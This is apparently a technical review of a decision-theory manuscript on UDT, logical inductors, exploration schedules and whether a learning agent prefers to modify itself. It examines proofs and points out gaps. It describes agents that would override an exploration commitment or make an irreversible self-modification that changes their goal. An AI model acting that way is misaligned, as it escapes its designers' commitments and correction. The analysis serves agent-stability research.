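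The manuscript gives an example of what goes wrong without the condition about evidence. Response A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other response, and B is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so A is always better by 0.1. But if choosing A is evidence that the other response will be the bad one, and choosing B is evidence that it will be the good one, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B.

The agent does not need the condition about evidence if it confines itself to situations in which its actual response is best whatever the response elsewhere. It can use its own estimates to check which situations qualify and then choose the best of them, but this may not be the global optimum.

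The game with two tries meets neither set of conditions, because the best choice for each press, green or red, is to match the other press. This branch therefore excludes the problem that makes coordination difficult for UDT 1.0.

### Trying every pair

The other branch adds a GLIE commitment. The agent must try every pair of responses infinitely often, while the share of rounds in which it departs from its best-looking pair tends to zero. The manuscript claims that the agent then needs no assumption about how the values of the pairs relate to each other. The argument has four steps:

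1. Because the agent tries each pair infinitely often, the average reward from these trials approaches the pair's true value.
2. The agent learns which pair is best and chooses it in nearly every round, so its average regret tends to zero. Exploration rounds become too rare to affect the average.
3. By fine-grained fairness, a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its stand-in combined with the response it would have forced. That combination is one of the ordinary pairs, so it is worth at most v.
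4. In each round, the agent's preference for modifying itself is therefore no larger than its regret, so the average preference tends to zero too.

Suppose the agent in the game explores in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, taking the four pairs in turn. In the first million rounds it tries each pair five times. Compared with pressing green twice every time, these trials lose 125 in total, or 0.000125 per round. An agent that started out pressing red twice would learn the payoff from pressing green twice.

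The 2018 proof compared successors at a single step, where a random press could spoil the comparison. Here exploration still causes a loss, but the average loss approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

The third step also lets the agent test every modification through its stand-in, so it never has to make a real one. A real modification could break the agent's commitment to explore. For example, if the agent permanently forced its second press to be green, it could never again try the pairs that end in red.

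But an agent can't learn from trials with stand-ins whether fine-grained fairness is true. In the earlier example of two players who think alike today but not tomorrow, an agent that only pretended to rewire itself to cooperate would keep observing an average of 0.75 and never learn that actually rewiring itself is worth 2.7.

The manuscript also claims that the agent can reach the conclusion from its own beliefs, because every quantity in the bound is one of its probabilities or expectations. This requires the modified successor to use the same logical inductor as the agent. If the successor had its own inductor, the agent would have to compare two sets of beliefs, and the manuscript leaves that case open.

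### Exploring on a schedule

The agent explores on a schedule, because it must be able to work out in advance, within a limited computing time, which rounds it will use to try each pair. This requirement comes from how Oesterheld and colleagues define randomness for rewards that may be deterministic, such as distant digits of π. They count a sequence of rewards as random with a given mean if no efficient rule can select in advance infinitely many rounds whose average reward differs from that mean.

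Trials on an efficiently computable schedule must therefore give the right average. A schedule that took much more computing time could give the wrong one. For example, suppose an option pays the next binary digit of π. A schedule that calculates each digit first and tries the option only when the digit is 1 would give an average of 1 instead of 1/2.

Truly random trials would also work if they were independent of the rewards. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality to *require* randomization, since some agents may have no independent source of it. They also object to *regret minimization*, a common standard for agents that randomize. (Regret here compares the agent's reward with what another action would have paid against the same prediction.) In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes the first option with probability p gets an expected reward of

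1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

and its regret is p²/4. Always taking the first option earns 3/4 but leaves a regret of 1/4. Never taking it brings regret down to zero but earns only 1/4.

The drawback of a schedule is that the environment may also be able to compute it. The troll in the Troll Bridge problem, for example, could blow up the bridge on every scheduled crossing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, for any deterministic way of choosing which hypothesis to test, some environment makes the tests misleading. The manuscript excludes such environments by assuming that each pair's rewards are random, in the sense above, around a fixed mean.

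### What the agent believes between trials

The agent can read the schedule too, so the proof appears to have a gap. The theorem is about the agent's estimates in *every* round. For a pair that the agent rarely chooses, the trials show only that its estimates are right on average in the rounds when it tries that pair. The manuscript concludes from this that the average error over all rounds tends to zero, which doesn't follow.

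Suppose the agent tries a pair only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 1,000 trials in the first million rounds. Its estimates could be exactly right in those trials and wrong by 0.5 in every other round, for an average error of 0.4995 over the million rounds. A logical inductor could make this mistake because in the other rounds it can work out that it won't choose the pair, which brings back the 0/0 problem.

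The gap affects the part of the theorem for which exploration matters most. A BRIA that covers the right hypotheses already has vanishing average regret without a separate commitment to explore. The commitment adds experience of pairs that the agent would otherwise stop choosing, and that experience is useful only if the agent applies it in rounds without a trial.

A simple repair is for the agent to keep, for each pair, the average reward from all its trials so far and use that average in every round until the next trial. Since the true means never change, these averages converge, and the errors vanish in all rounds. But the agent would then rely on a table of averages instead of a logical inductor's conditional expectations. The result would also be close to the earlier one about GLIE learning rules, with fine-grained fairness added to cover self-modification.

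Other steps also need outside checking. The manuscript says that a suitable BRIA exists, but it must also show that an agent is a BRIA if it follows a schedule and otherwise picks the best-looking pair. It claims that its conditions on learning are necessary as well as sufficient, but the argument relies on the agent often choosing the pair whose rewards it fails to track. If the agent rarely chose that pair, the failure might not affect the average. An appendix is meant to show that the two conditions in the branch without exploration are weaker than full independence, but its example violates the condition about evidence.

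### What a zero average allows

Even if the theorem is correct, an agent whose average preference for modifying itself tends to zero can still prefer to do so in infinitely many rounds. Suppose it prefers a modification by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and by 0 in all others. After a million rounds, there have been 1,000 in which it would have modified itself if it could, but its average preference is 0.001 and tends to zero as the rounds continue.

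One such round may end the chain if the change is irreversible and the new program has a different goal or decision rule. The theorem assumes that the same agent keeps learning, so it doesn't cover what happens after such a change. The comparison may also leave out most of the harm, because a BRIA counts only the reward for the current round.

In the game, the commitment makes the agent press red twice in infinitely many rounds, for a reward of 5 in each. Because the agent knows the schedule, it also knows that in each of these rounds it could get 10 by pressing green and rewiring its second press to green. It therefore prefers the modification by a margin of 5, and would cancel the trial if it were free to act on that preference. The commitment has to override the agent's judgement in exactly the rounds where exploring lowers its reward.

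The theorem covers only modifications that change one response, while cancelling the whole exploration schedule changes infinitely many. It therefore doesn't show that the agent would want to keep such a commitment, and a maximizer still has its usual reason to drop exploration.

An agent that uses running averages, as in the repair above, has a stronger guarantee. For any fixed margin, there is a round after which no modification looks better by more than that margin, except during trials. If the agent modifies itself only when the advantage exceeds the margin, and never during a trial, it eventually stops modifying itself. But the definition of randomness puts no limit on how long the averages take to settle, so the agent may make an irreversible change first.

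### Exploring two responses together

The manuscript requires the agent to try every *pair* infinitely often but doesn't say how to arrange this. Exploring each response separately may not be enough. Suppose the agent usually presses red on both tries. On each try in round t, it explores with probability 1/t by tossing a coin, independently of the other try. The chance that exploration makes it press green twice in round t is

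1/(2t) × 1/(2t) = 1/(4t²).

These probabilities add up to only about 0.41. The chance that it never happens, even in infinitely many rounds, is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/16) × (1 − 1/36) × … = 2/π,

or about 64%. The agent presses green on the first try infinitely often, and likewise on the second, but it will probably never learn what two green presses pay.

The agent can avoid this by deciding once per round whether to explore and then drawing both presses together. If it explores in round t with probability 1/t and picks one of the four pairs at random, each pair has probability 1/(4t), and these probabilities add up to infinity. Exploring independently on each press with probability 1/√t could achieve the same coverage, but the agent would explore on one or both presses in about 4,000 of the first million rounds, instead of about 14. A fixed schedule that cycles through the pairs also works,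 and it satisfies the manuscript's requirement that the agent know its trials in advance.

Larger modifications would require more trials. To test one that forces ten responses, the agent has to try combinations of those ten and its stand-in, eleven responses in all. With two options for each, there are 2,048 combinations, and the agent would have to try every one infinitely often.
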